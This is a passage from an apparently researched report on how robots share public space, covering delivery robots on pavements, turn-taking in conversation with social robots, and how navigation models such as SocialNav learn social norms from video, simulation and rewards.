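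Coco also offers something in return for its use of the pavement. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company will send data about obstacles to BlindSquare, an app for blind pedestrians. In a Next City article republished by WDBO, Coco suggests that its routing data could show a city where adding kerb ramps would open up the most ground to wheelchair users. If this works, it is a valuable form of reciprocity. But it doesn't help a person whose way a robot is blocking at that moment, and people who don't use the app get nothing from the data.

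### Who pays when one side always gives way

When the two robots broke the bus shelters, Chicago held the companies responsible for the repairs. The owner of a shelter can bill for broken glass, but pedestrians cannot bill for having to step aside, wait for a late bus or detour to the next kerb ramp. They bear these inconveniences, while the customer and the company benefit from the delivery.

For most people each inconvenience is tiny, and a city might reasonably accept it in exchange for fewer cars. As in the airport, though, the burden falls unevenly, and a wheelchair user may have to reverse to the last driveway. Cities could shift some of the burden back to the companies by charging them to use the pavement or fining them for blocking ramps. A Glendale councillor has suggested that the city take a share of the companies' revenue. But this money does little for the person who had to reverse,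 so companies should first have to keep the route open.

Operators expect people to object less as they get used to the robots. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, which is introducing Coco's robots in Britain, told critics that "the reality is that they blend in". The videos from Milton Keynes and Northampton partly support him, since people there treated the robots as unremarkable. Rules of conduct change, and pedestrians may come to regard robots as they regard trams, which nobody expects to give way. *Making Sense of Public Space* suggests that lessons on living with robots could become a necessary trade-off if robots contribute substantially to public services.

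A tram, however, runs on rails, so people can rely on where it will go and stay out of its way. The delivery robots in the videos took priority without being predictable, and the people who had stopped looking at them were still pulling in trolleys and squeezing past lampposts. That looks more like a breach that people have learned to put up with than a new rule. Opinion polls can't settle the matter. Living Streets cites a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of people in the UK said that robots should not be on pavements, but many of them live in places that have none.

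A better test would compare the same streets soon after robots arrive and again two years later. If a new rule had formed, people would make fewer last-second corrections, and wheelchair users and blind pedestrians would get through as easily as before the robots. The corrections would continue, and disabled pedestrians would still be stuck or missing from the street, if people had only stopped complaining. Chicago could make the first count on the South Side now, and it has until May 2027 to decide whether there will be a second.

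## Turn-taking: a talking robot and the people around it

In July 2022, a visitor to the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a science museum in Paris, asked a dancing robot for a joke. The robot, a Pepper, the same humanoid model as in the Naples experiment, kept dancing and did not answer. One of two people standing behind him explained that it hadn't finished its dance, and the other told him that he was disturbing it. The robot then told him to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop. He said it, and 1.7 seconds later the robot replied that it couldn't stop because it was not dancing. All three people laughed, and one bystander said that the robot was trolling him.

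Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) transcribed this exchange in *Playing the Robot's Advocate* from recordings of 100 encounters in the museum's hall. The robot had ignored a request and then contradicted both itself and what everyone could see. The bystanders gave the visitor ways to make sense of this, first treating the robot as a performer who needed to finish and then as a joker.

In a second encounter, the robot had just explained that its name means "chili pepper" when a girl called Emilie laughed and jumped towards it. It answered "Pardon?", as it is programmed to do when it detects sound but can't pick out any words. Emilie shouted that she hadn't said anything. This prompted the two people with her to tell her that the robot had introduced itself, so she should introduce herself, and she gave it her name.

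This is the conversational form of accommodation work, although these bystanders also had aims of their own, such as sharing a joke or teaching a child. Rudaz and Licoppe call the practice recurrent but don't count how often it happens, and they chose encounters in which it did. Even so, the two cases show how field trials can mislead. A log of the first conversation would show a visitor who stayed, laughed and called it funny, but much of the credit would belong to the people behind him. A traveller alone at a station information desk would get no such help.

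### The rules of taking turns

The bystanders had something to explain because the visitor had asked the robot a question, and a question obliges somebody to answer. The classic account of such obligations is by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, who worked from audio recordings of natural conversation. A speaker builds a turn out of units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and listeners can usually tell in advance roughly where a unit will end. The end of a unit is a transition-relevance place, a point at which somebody else may take over. Three rules apply there, in order:

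1. If the current speaker has selected somebody, for example by asking "Ben, you want some?", that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on.

If the current speaker does go on, the rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until somebody else takes over.

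The first person to start speaking gets the turn, and if nobody does, the current speaker may continue. People who want to speak must therefore start as early as they can, without waiting to see whether a silence develops. This puts a slow robot at a serious disadvantage in a group. It can speak when somebody selects it, but it will almost never win a turn that is open to everyone.

The rules also explain most cases of two people talking at once. In an example from Sacks and colleagues, a caller starts to give his name while the person asking is still adding "please sir" to a question that was already complete. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, measured such overlaps in 348 American telephone conversations and found that both people were speaking only 3.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73 percent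 involved a backchannel (a short "yeah" or "mm hm" that shows the listener is following) or a similar token of agreement. A robot that stops talking whenever it hears another voice would therefore keep stopping for people who were encouraging it to go on.

### How quickly people answer

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared the timing of informal conversation in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises their results: the average gap between a yes-or-no question and the response was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. An answer that starts before the question ends counts as a negative gap, so the Japanese average doesn't mean that every reply came 7 milliseconds after the question. In every language, people confirmed faster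 than they disconfirmed, and they answered faster when the questioner was looking at them.

Other work has found a wider range of average gaps between turns. *Human turn-taking development*, a review, cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average was 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of three-quarters of a second for 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language. The methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a robot maker should not treat 200 milliseconds as universal.

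Within a language, a departure from the usual timing carries meaning, so a robot may seem reluctant when it is only slow to reply. Levinson and Torreira cite corpus research on English in which gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tended to come before refusals, disagreements and other unwelcome responses. In one telephone call, a man asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers "Probably not" himself.

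### What gaze adds

Speakers tend to look away as they begin a turn and to look at their partner as they finish, according to *Speaking and Listening with the Eyes*. Some studies support the idea that speakers use this closing look to hand over the turn, but Levinson and Torreira find it hard to substantiate. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* also describes a rival account, in which gaze follows stretches of talk longer than a single turn, so a questioner keeps looking until the answer is complete. People change speakers faster on the telephone, where they can't see each other, than they do face to face.

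Gaze is probably more useful for showing who should speak next than for showing when. When two people talk, a question is by default for the other person, but in a group of four, "What do you think?" is addressed to nobody in particular unless the speaker looks at someone. A robot has to read such looks and control its own gaze. In Paris, Pepper was facing the man when it explained how to make it stop dancing, and he took the advice as meant for him.

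### Why waiting for silence fails

Many talking machines treat a fixed length of silence as the end of a person's turn. Suppose a visitor asks a robot where the toilets are, and the robot waits for 700 milliseconds of silence, then takes another half a second to work out and begin its reply. The table compares this robot with a person who answers after the usual gap. The human column uses Levinson and Torreira's estimate that people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word.

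| Time from the end of the question | Human listener | Robot with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 400 milliseconds before | Begins to prepare an answer | Records the question |
| 0 | Hears the last word | Starts to time the silence |
| 200 milliseconds after | Begins to speak | Waits |
| 700 milliseconds after | Is half a second into the answer | Decides that the visitor has finished |
| 1,200 milliseconds after | Has probably finished a short answer | Begins to speak |

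The visitor has half a second to suspect that something is wrong before the robot speaks. If the visitor repeats the question after one second, they and the robot talk at the same time.

The person in the table must have begun preparing before the question ended. Levinson and Torreira found that waiting for silence before reacting would be too slow. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell a pause from the silent stretch inside some consonants, which can last nearly that long, and another 350 to choose between two ready-made responses. The total is 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82 percent of changes of speaker in the recordings they reviewed came within 500.

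Shortening the robot's threshold would make it reply sooner, but people also pause within their own turns. Levinson and Torreira report that these pauses average about 140 milliseconds longer than the silences between speakers. The silences a robot should wait through therefore tend to be longer than the ones in which it should speak, so no threshold can separate them.

A delay is still better than an interruption for someone who stammers, is speaking a second language or comes from a community where long gaps are normal. People also adapt to the gaps left by whoever they are talking to. A robot that can't answer quickly could at least turn towards the visitor at once, so that it seems to be preparing a reply rather than failing to hear.

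### Predicting the next two seconds

Voice activity projection (VAP) replaces the silence timer with a forecast. The original model takes in the sound of a conversation and the record of who has been speaking, and predicts who will be speaking during the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four stretches of unequal length and treats each person as either speaking or silent in each stretch. With two people, this gives

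2^(2 × 4) = 256 possible futures.

The model assigns a probability to each of them. It learns without human labels, because the rest of each recording shows what happened next.

Cano, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation*, add video of each speaker's face. Their system adapts networks that other researchers had trained on related tasks, such as detecting who is talking, and lets each speaker's network draw on what the other speaker is doing. It estimates the chance of a change of speaker by adding up the probabilities of all the futures in which the current speaker falls silent and the other takes over. It calculates the chance of a backchannel, or of both people talking at once, in the same way.

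The team designed the system for Haru, a robot meant to sit with two people and help their conversation along. If the model predicts that the speaker will continue, the robot should keep looking at that person. If it predicts a change of speaker, the robot should prepare to look at the other person. If it predicts only an "mm hm", the robot should do nothing. After a long silence or a one-sided exchange, the robot should turn to whoever has spoken less. A robot taking part in the conversation itself could use the same predictions to begin composing its reply before the visitor stopped speaking.

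Starting with gaze seems wise, because a robot that turns its head too early makes a smaller mistake than one that speaks too early and interrupts somebody. But a model trained on conversations between people only learns to predict when people will take turns. It doesn't learn who should speak next or when people would welcome a remark from a machine.

Full-duplex speech models, which listen while they speak, take this further by combining timing and content in one system. Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles its own speech and the user's as two parallel streams of sound, so it doesn't need a separate rule for when a turn ends. It can respond in about 200 milliseconds, which removes much of the delay in the table above. A robot using Moshi would still need a way to work out who is talking to whom, because the model has only one stream for the user, and in a museum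 hall that stream would mix several people's voices.

### Several speakers at once

Forecasting gets harder as people are added because the number of possible futures grows rapidly. Under the scheme with four stretches, three speakers have 4,096 possible futures and six have more than 16 million. Patamia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two recent responses to this problem in *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction*. Triadic VAP extends the forecast to exactly three speakers, and MuVAP describes people by their roles in the conversation, so it can handle groups of different sizes.

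Patamia and colleagues mainly show how much a system's performance depends on the information the test gives it. They used VoxConverse, a collection of online videos including debates, panel discussions and talk shows. In one test, they told the system when a stretch of speech had just ended and asked whether the floor had passed to somebody else. In another, the system had to find the changes of speaker itself, to within half a second. Its first stage scans the sound for any moment when the floor might change, and its second checks those moments against evidence such as the wording, the voices and a forecast of who will speak.

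The scores in the table below are mostly F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the real events and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The system's macro-F1 was 0.849 when it was given the points at which to decide, but its F1 was 0.552 when it had to find those points itself. The first stage had found a nearby candidate for 96 percent of the real changes, so most of the difficulty was in rejecting false candidates.

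A silence detector did far worse, with an F1 of 0.196. It raised 12,026 false alarms in about 2,600 minutes of video, or one every 13 seconds. The full system raised one about every 50 seconds, which would still make a robot tiresome if it spoke up every time.

The system had particular trouble with backchannels. Even when Patamia and colleagues told it where to decide, it recognised only 28 percent of overlapping backchannels as leaving the floor with the same speaker. It also scored lower on recordings that were mostly in languages other than English (0.488 against 0.645), though those recordings differed in other ways. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which the team derived automatically from notes on who spoke when. In a check of 300 clips, human judgements of whether the floor had changed hands matched the key 86 percent of the time.

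Dourado, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation*, looked more closely at gaze in free conversations in Danish among groups of four, in quiet and in noise. For each change of speaker, their model used the preceding three seconds to predict whether the next speaker would leave a gap or overlap with the current one. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.58 with gaze and related social information alone, and adding the current speaker's loudness raised this to 0.76.

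| Study | Recordings | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cano and colleagues | Two people, one explaining a subject to the other | Tell whether the speaker keeps the floor | F1 0.97 |
| Cano and colleagues | Two people with Haru present | Foresee a change of speaker | F1 0.91 |
| Cano and colleagues | Two people, one explaining a subject to the other | Foresee a backchannel | F1 0.45 |
| Dourado and colleagues | Four people, quiet and noisy | Tell a coming gap from an overlap | AUC 0.76 |
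| Patamia and colleagues | Online video, many speakers | Judge a change at a given moment | Macro-F1 0.849 |
| Patamia and colleagues | Online video, many speakers | Find the changes unaided | F1 0.552 |
| Patamia and colleagues | Three people, seven groups | Find the changes unaided | F1 0.343 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the systems. Patamia and colleagues compared several methods on equal terms in the three-person recordings. Triadic VAP scored 0.382 and MuVAP 0.346, but none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. Removing gaze from Patamia and colleagues' system made almost no difference on these recordings. Gaze may still matter for choosing the next speaker, which the system did not have to predict.

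### From recordings to a museum hall

All of these scores come from recordings. Patamia and colleagues processed theirs offline, and their system used a little of the audio that followed each moment to judge that moment, which a robot can't do in live conversation. Dourado and colleagues' model held up well in noise, scoring between 0.74 and 0.77 in every condition, but each speaker wore a close microphone and the team had cleaned the signal. A robot in a station has to pick a voice out of announcements, other conversations and the sound of its own motors.

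Researchers have run the audio-only version of VAP in real time, but Cano and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated a system comparable to the version with faces live on a physical robot. The robot would have to track faces, process sound, synchronize the two and control its own movements at once, and any delay would reduce the advantage of predicting. Cano and colleagues also want the system to report when a face is missing or the sound is poor, so that the robot can become more cautious. That is sensible, but it may leave the robot cautious most of the time in a busy hall.

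Robots in public places have had much more basic problems. Noise caused speech recognition to fail on the small mall robot that feigned a headache, and Pepper treated a child's laugh as a remark it had misheard. Better timing alone would not have helped either robot, though neither case shows that prediction would fail in public.

### Who is talking to whom

A robot in public overhears a lot of talk that isn't meant for it. When the man in Paris turned round to the people behind him, the three of them briefly talked among themselves and referred to the robot in the third person. Rudaz and Licoppe found this typical of groups dealing with Pepper. A robot can use this behaviour, because a speaker who turns away from it and calls it "it" is giving two good signs that the robot should keep quiet.

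People also use their voices to show which remarks are meant for the robot. In *Everything Counts* (2025), two people with a robot alternate between covert remarks to each other and remarks they want it to hear. A person in the robot's place would notice the lowered voices and politely ignore them, as strangers in a lift do. A robot with good microphones that can't tell the two kinds of remark apart would treat both as input, and improving its hearing would make this worse.

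No single cue is enough for a robot to decide when to respond. Responding only when somebody is looking at it would rule out much of the talk behind the visitor. But Emilie was right in front of Pepper and had just jumped towards it, so the robot also needed to recognise that a laugh doesn't call for a reply. Nor is laughter always a sign of success. The three people in the first encounter were laughing at a failure, and a robot that counted this as success would learn to repeat the failure.

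### Before the first word

Approaching someone in the right way, as the mall robots tried to do, is only part of starting a conversation. Rudaz, Tatarian and colleagues (2022), in *Coming Into Sight or Coming Into Existence*, filmed 80 people who each walked into a laboratory where a Pepper robot stood motionless. Each time, the robot then turned its head to follow the person's gaze, said "bonjour", waved, and introduced itself as a travel agent.

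One woman had been looking around the room for 11 seconds when the robot's head moved. She and the robot then looked at each other for more than six seconds. It said "bonjour", and she did not respond. About two seconds later, as it began to wave, she hurriedly waved back, smiled and said "bonjour". Rudaz and colleagues read her haste as a sign that she felt she had missed the first greeting. They think the robot had been an object to her until then, and that its first word was not enough to make it somebody she could greet. They describe such delays as extremely common in their recordings.

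A man in the same experiment made the opposite mistake. He was straightening his clothes when the robot's head turned towards him. He stopped, said a quiet hello and stepped forward, evidently expecting it to do something. Nothing happened for more than six seconds, and he stepped back. When the robot said "bonjour", he put out his hand, withdrew it and answered in words. Then its arm began to rise, and he put out his hand again before turning the gesture into a wave.

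The robot had only been tracking his gaze, but between people a look like that comes just before a greeting. A robot should therefore not turn to face anyone until it is ready to speak. The robot's motionless start was also a problem, because it then appeared to come to life suddenly. People usually see each other coming and have time to adjust, and shop assistants are already busy when a customer arrives. Rudaz, Tatarian and colleagues (2023) conclude in *From inanimate object to agent* that it matters whether a robot first appears as an immobile object or is already doing something.

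That conclusion is plausible and takes little effort to act on, but the experiment did not test it directly. Everybody met the motionless robot, so we can't tell how many people would have returned the first "bonjour" if it had been moving when they came in. People also stay in the room during a laboratory experiment, whereas in a station the woman would probably have left before the robot turned its head.

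The robot's fixed script caused both misunderstandings, since it greeted people at the same step whether or not they had already said hello. Sometimes the timing happened to work, and participants took the robot's next movement as a reply to their greeting. In *When to Say "Hi"*, Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues (2025) tried to have a robot learn the timing. They put a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, at an information point in the Deutsches Museum in Bonn and recorded 201 encounters, each with one visitor. They used these recordings to train a system that determines from a visitor's body language when a greeting is due and whether the visitor or the robot will open the conversation. They report that it performs well enough to do both.

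This is more useful for a public robot than another laboratory script, because the examples come from museum visitors who had other things to see and could walk away. But all of those visitors were alone. When a family arrives at the desk, the robot has to work out who will speak first, and a child may speak before the parents do.

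## Learning from video how to move: the SocialNav model

The greeting robot in Bonn had only a small set of recorded encounters to learn from. A robot learning how to move can draw on far more material, because people have posted many videos of walks through cities online. In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba's mapping business Amap, used such footage to train a robot navigation model meant to respect social norms as well as avoid collisions. Video is attractive for this because a model can copy people who follow a rule even if nobody can state it.

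### From footage to journeys

To learn from a video filmed by someone walking, a robot needs to know the path that person took. Software recovers the path from how the scene shifts between frames, building a three-dimensional model of the street and locating the camera within it. A small street nearby and a large one farther away can look the same to a single camera, so a separate network estimates real distances to set the scale in metres. The software then picks points along the path and treats the stretch between two of them as a journey from a start to a goal.

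The model is trained by imitation learning. It gets the last few images, the camera's position for each, and the position of the goal, and it predicts the next five positions. Training adjusts the model until its predictions resemble what the walker did.

CityWalker, the model that Guo and colleagues set out to beat, had already learned from walking videos shot in New York. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, estimate that so many of its scenes repeat that only about 200 hours of its footage are effective data. SocialNav combines video with several other kinds of material:

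| Training material | Samples | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys from video | 2.0 million | People filming as they explore cities |
| Simulated journeys | 1.7 million | A route planner in digital copies of streets, malls and offices, and in an invented city |
| Robot journeys | 340,000 | Existing recordings of real robots |
| Images with permitted ground marked | 1.2 million | Human annotators |
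| Written reasoning about where to go | 825,000 | A larger vision-language model |
| General questions about images | 1.0 million | Existing collections |

Some of the simulated journeys begin beside the proper path with the robot facing the wrong way. The model learns from these journeys how to recover from mistakes, which people in walking videos rarely need to do.

Some of the robot journeys come from the University of Texas at Austin's *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, which people made by steering robots considerately among pedestrians. It holds 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles (40 kilometres) around the university's campus. A thesis that presents the dataset, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), argues that demonstrating considerate driving is easier than defining its rules. People who met a robot trained on SCAND judged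 it safer and more socially compliant than one with a standard planner. But someone has to steer the robot throughout the recording. In *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023), Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues put the sensors on 13 walking people instead and collected about 100 kilometres of data in 20 hours. Internet video takes even less effort to collect, but unlike SCAND, it can't show how pedestrians respond to a robot.

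### Three stages and a reward

SocialNav has two parts. A vision-language model interprets the scene, and a smaller network, which Guo and colleagues call the action expert, turns that interpretation into a path. In the first stage of training, both parts learn from the video, the simulated journeys, the marked images and the texts. In the second stage, only the action expert continues to learn from the real robots, so that its paths suit a robot's sensors and movements.

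The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out different paths and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. It takes place in the invented city, where the software knows exactly which ground is permitted. The reward is

R = R_social + λ₁R_expert + λ₂R_smooth + λ₃R_efficiency,

where each λ is a weight. The four terms are:

- R_social compares how far the robot stays from forbidden ground with how far an expert path stays from it. It equals 2σ((d − d*)/0.5), where d is the robot's average distance in metres to the nearest forbidden spot, d* is the expert's, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A robot that matches the expert earns 1.
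- R_expert is higher the closer the path lies to the expert's and the more nearly it points the same way.
- R_smooth is higher when the steps have similar lengths, which discourages jerky movement.
- R_efficiency compares how far the robot gets from its starting point with how far the expert gets.

None of these terms refers to people. Guo and colleagues write that the distance map behind the social term encodes social distancing, but the map shows distances to the edge of the permitted ground, not to people.

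The social term may even teach robots to drive in the middle of the pavement, a habit that drew complaints in Coral Gables. The simulated experts follow the centre lines of the paths, because annotators drew the routes there. On a pavement 2.4 metres wide between a road and a wall, a robot in the middle would match the expert and earn a reward of 1. A robot that kept 60 centimetres from one edge, to leave room for others, would earn about 0.46.

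### What the compliance score measures

Guo and colleagues tested SocialNav in nine simulated places it had not seen before: three parks, three streets, two offices and a campus. A simulated four-legged robot made 20 journeys in each. A journey succeeded if the robot came within three metres of its goal with fewer than three collisions. Distance compliance is the share of the distance travelled that lay on permitted ground, and a failed journey scores zero. Time compliance is calculated the same way from travel time and gave nearly identical results.

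Because failures count as zero, a model can raise its compliance score just by arriving more often. Dividing compliance by success removes this effect and gives the last column of the table.

| Model and training material | Success (%) | Distance compliance (%) | Compliance on successful journeys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 47.8 | 36.1 | 76 |
| SocialNav, robot journeys only | 65.0 | 58.0 | 89 |
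| With video added | 76.7 | 62.9 | 82 |
| With simulation added | 82.2 | 69.8 | 85 |
| With marked ground and texts added | 84.4 | 78.2 | 93 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 86.1 | 82.5 | 96 |

SocialNav's compliance score is more than double CityWalker's, but much of that difference comes from failed journeys. On completed journeys, SocialNav still did clearly better, staying on permitted ground for 96 percent of the distance, compared with 76 percent for CityWalker.

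Adding the video raised success by nearly 12 points but, surprisingly, lowered compliance on successful journeys from 89 to 82 percent. The additional journeys the robot completed may have been harder, with more forbidden ground to avoid. Even so, these figures provide no evidence that video of people walking taught the model which ground to avoid. Compliance rose most when Guo and colleagues added the texts and the images on which people had marked the permitted ground. When they ran the reinforcement learning without the social term, success hardly changed, at 84.7 percent, but distance compliance dropped to 61.4 percent.

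The score therefore measures only whether the robot stays on ground meant for pedestrians. The annotators counted pavements, pedestrian streets, marked crossings, plazas and outdoor stairs as permitted, and car, bus and cycle lanes, lawns, flower beds and water as forbidden. Indoors, they counted all floor without obstacles as permitted, so the score does not measure manners in the two offices.

The score measures nothing else about conduct. A robot could drive between a parent and a child, stop in front of a lift or cross the road on a red light and still get full marks, as long as it stayed on permitted ground. It could even bump into two people, because a run with two collisions still counts as a success, and hitting a person counts the same as hitting a wall. The robot also has few chances to offend in subtler ways, because there are at most six simulated pedestrians per 100 metres of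 path, each walks to a random destination, and none reacts to the robot.

Keeping off the flower beds is a real social rule, and robots trained only to reach a goal often break it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, which covers where a robot may go, should also cover conventions that depend on context. For their real-world tests at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall, they reported only how often the robot completed its journey. SocialNav completed 51 of 60 journeys and CityWalker completed 37.

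Guo and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with recorded journeys that humans had steered. In crowds, SocialNav's largest error in direction averaged 7.6 degrees, against 12.0 for CityWalker. Its predictions were closer to the paths people took, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that it is closer to human norms of walking. But a model can reproduce those paths without having learned why people took them.

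### A queue seen from outside

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of clips of people joining queues at coffee stalls. In nearly all of them, the newcomer stops about 80 centimetres behind the last person and faces the same way. The model could learn to stay 80 centimetres behind whoever is in front. The people are following a different rule, that customers are served in the order they arrived, and they stand as they do to show their place in that order. Both rules predict the same path in these clips, so a model that has learned only the spacing makes no mistakes from which it could learn the order.

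The two rules lead to different behaviour in unusual situations. If a customer in the middle of the line leaves a two-metre gap to keep a doorway clear, a robot that has learned only the spacing drives into the gap, ahead of everyone behind it. If a second till opens near the end of the queue, the people at the back check whether those in front want to go first, but the robot heads straight for the till. If a woman steps out to pick up a dropped glove, the robot closes up behind the next person and treats her as a queue-jumper when she returns.

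Such moments barely register in training. Say they occur in one clip out of 500, and that a model with the spacing rule is then a metre further off than a model with the order rule. Averaged over all the clips, its error is larger by two millimetres. Xia and colleagues express the general point in a formula for a model's average error:

R(f) = Σ p(z) r(z).

Here p(z) is how often a kind of situation z occurs, and r(z) is the model's average error in it. If p(z) is tiny, the situation adds little to the overall error even when the model always gets it wrong. So a low overall error doesn't show that a model has learned the rule.

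Video might still teach a model the order of a queue if it includes moments when the possible rules predict different behaviour. With enough clips of second tills and dropped gloves, the spacing rule would start to fail. A model that has already read about queues may need only a few such clips, because the right rule is already among its candidates. Children also learn a good deal about queuing by watching, though adults correct them when they push in.

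### What street footage leaves out

Walking videos contain few of those moments, partly because people mostly behave well. When a walker breaks a rule, nothing in the recovered path marks it as a mistake, so an imitation model learns from that stretch as it would from any other. The frames may show somebody glaring or jumping aside, but the model is trained to reproduce the walker's path whether or not anyone objected.

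The camera also points away from the person whose behaviour the model is copying. Its movement may reveal a turn of the body, but not a glance, a nod or an apologetic smile. The footage can show the same path whether a walker murmurs "sorry" while squeezing between two friends or barges through. In the terms Brown and colleagues used at the airport, the footage can help a robot recognise what other people are doing, but it omits much of what the walker did to make their own movements understandable. Passers-by who don't want to be in the picture may also give somebody filming more room than usual.

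Filtering the video can also remove examples of tacit conduct. Xia and colleagues compiled about 500 hours of video from 30 cities and removed clips in which the walker goes through a doorway, climbs stairs or takes a lift. This makes sense for a model of outdoor walking on level ground, but doors and lifts are where people wait for others to come out, hold the door and settle who goes first.

A robot might not learn how to behave even from a perfect record of how people walk, because people may hold it to different rules. A robot that copied how pedestrians pass in a narrow place would rely on the other person to give way too, but in Coral Gables it must always yield. In a crowded aisle, a heavy machine might alarm someone even if it passed no closer than another shopper would. SocialNav's annotators also counted outdoor stairs as permitted, which suits a four-legged robot but not a delivery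 robot on wheels.

### Adding to what the model sees

One remedy is to show a model bad conduct as well as good. *NavWareSet* (2026) contains recordings of two robots that behave considerately in some runs and inconsiderately in others, in seven indoor set-ups, with people's positions marked. If two runs differ only in whether the robot drives into a gap in a queue or waits, a model can learn from the contrast that entering the gap is wrong, which it could not learn from any number of good runs alone. However, researchers can only stage breaches of rules they already know, so rules that nobody has noticed will be missing from the bad examples too.

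Another approach is to train the model to use people's posture, since a turned hip or shoulder can show where someone is about to go. In *HUMAIN*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a large "teacher" model on SCAND with the positions of people's joints as an extra input. They then trained a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's internal representation from camera images alone, so that the robot would not need to track joints while driving. On about 2,000 new examples from another robot, the student's predicted positions were off by 57.8 centimetres on average, compared with 75.3 for the best earlier model.

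Body language explains almost none of that improvement. A student model whose teacher received no joint data was off by 58.5 centimetres, only 7 millimetres more than the student whose teacher did, and its heading error was slightly smaller. Song and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to giving their model the goal's coordinates, whereas the earlier camera-based models were given a picture of the goal. Posture may still matter a great deal in a few moments, but an average would hide that effect. Song and colleagues also warn that SCAND may reflect the preferences of the people who steered its robots, so a model that matches it more closely may be learning their habits.

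Xia and colleagues search for the rare moments directly. Their software describes each clip by the objects in view, their positions and how the walker moves, then gives unusual combinations a high score. It separately looks for clips where the model's prediction was far off, because unusual scenes are not always the hardest to predict. Developers can then see whether to fix a failure with more data or a better model.

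This should help with a scene that looks strange, such as a parade or a flooded pavement. It is less likely to find the queue with a gap, which such software registers only as several people standing and a walker slowing down. Finding a clip also doesn't explain it. Xia and colleagues note that recovered paths "do not explain why the demonstrated path is appropriate", and they have a vision-language model write the explanations, including which rules of interaction apply. Those rules come from that model's earlier training, and the video prompts the model to state them.

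### Supplying the rule

If the footage doesn't show a rule, developers can build it into the reward. Guo and colleagues did this for rules about where the robot may travel, arguing that copying behaviour "fails to capture the causal structure underlying normative conduct". *RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that do refer to people. Its robot practises four skills in simulation: avoiding someone who approaches, yielding to someone who crosses, joining a stream of pedestrians and passing a group in conversation. When passing a group, it loses reward if it enters a circle that extends 65 centimetres beyond them. The simulator contains data on who belongs to the group, but the finished robot has to rely on its camera and depth sensor.

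A model can't learn to yield from rewards if it never yields while practising. Pang and colleagues therefore nudge some of its trial paths towards the desired behaviour, score them, and train the model to produce the better ones without the nudge. In 600 simulated journeys, success rose from 57.5 to 63.3 percent and the share ending in a collision with a pedestrian fell from 25.0 to 14.7 percent. The rewards seem to account for most of the drop in collisions, since training with the same rewards but no nudging lowered the rate to 15.7 percent.

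That is a large improvement, but the robot still hits somebody on one journey in seven, so it is far from ready for a station. The simulated pedestrians also don't respond fully to the robot, so it can't learn the mutual adjustment that went wrong between the cleaning robot and the mother with her child. Pang and colleagues say that they designed the objectives by hand and that the robot did not discover any norms from human behaviour, so their experiment shows that a robot can learn to follow a rule about groups once somebody has written it down.

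Vision-language models can supply rules without anyone writing each one, since they have learned about queues and photographs from text and images. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have a conventional planner propose three to six collision-free paths and draw them on the camera image. A vision-language model then picks the path that best fits ordinary social conventions. The team first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the most polite path in each of 4,851 images from SCAND, then trained a smaller, faster model on those choices.

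The team tested a four-legged robot in four staged scenes, with three trials in each. It had to keep clear of someone on a ladder and avoid coming between two people talking as they walked, crossing in front of a photographer, or cutting into a queue at a vending machine. With SocialNav, the robot never entered the areas the team had marked off limits. With ViNT, a navigation model whose training data included SCAND, it entered them in three of the scenes and spent an average of 12 of its 46 seconds in the area where the person on the ladder might have fallen. In the fourth scene, it tried to go round the queue and got stuck against a wall.

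ViNT's failures are good evidence that considerate demonstrations alone may not teach these rules. The other robot's success is harder to interpret, because there were only twelve trials and the team chose both the scenes and the right answers. In the queue scene, the forbidden area was the space between the people waiting, so a robot that went round them and stopped at the machine would also have scored perfectly. The vision-language model receives only the current image, and the team warns that it can miss the part of a long queue outside the frame. Newer models may choose better, but they will also miss the end of that queue unless the robot looks for it or remembers it. Question-answering tests measure more directly how well such models identify what is appropriate.

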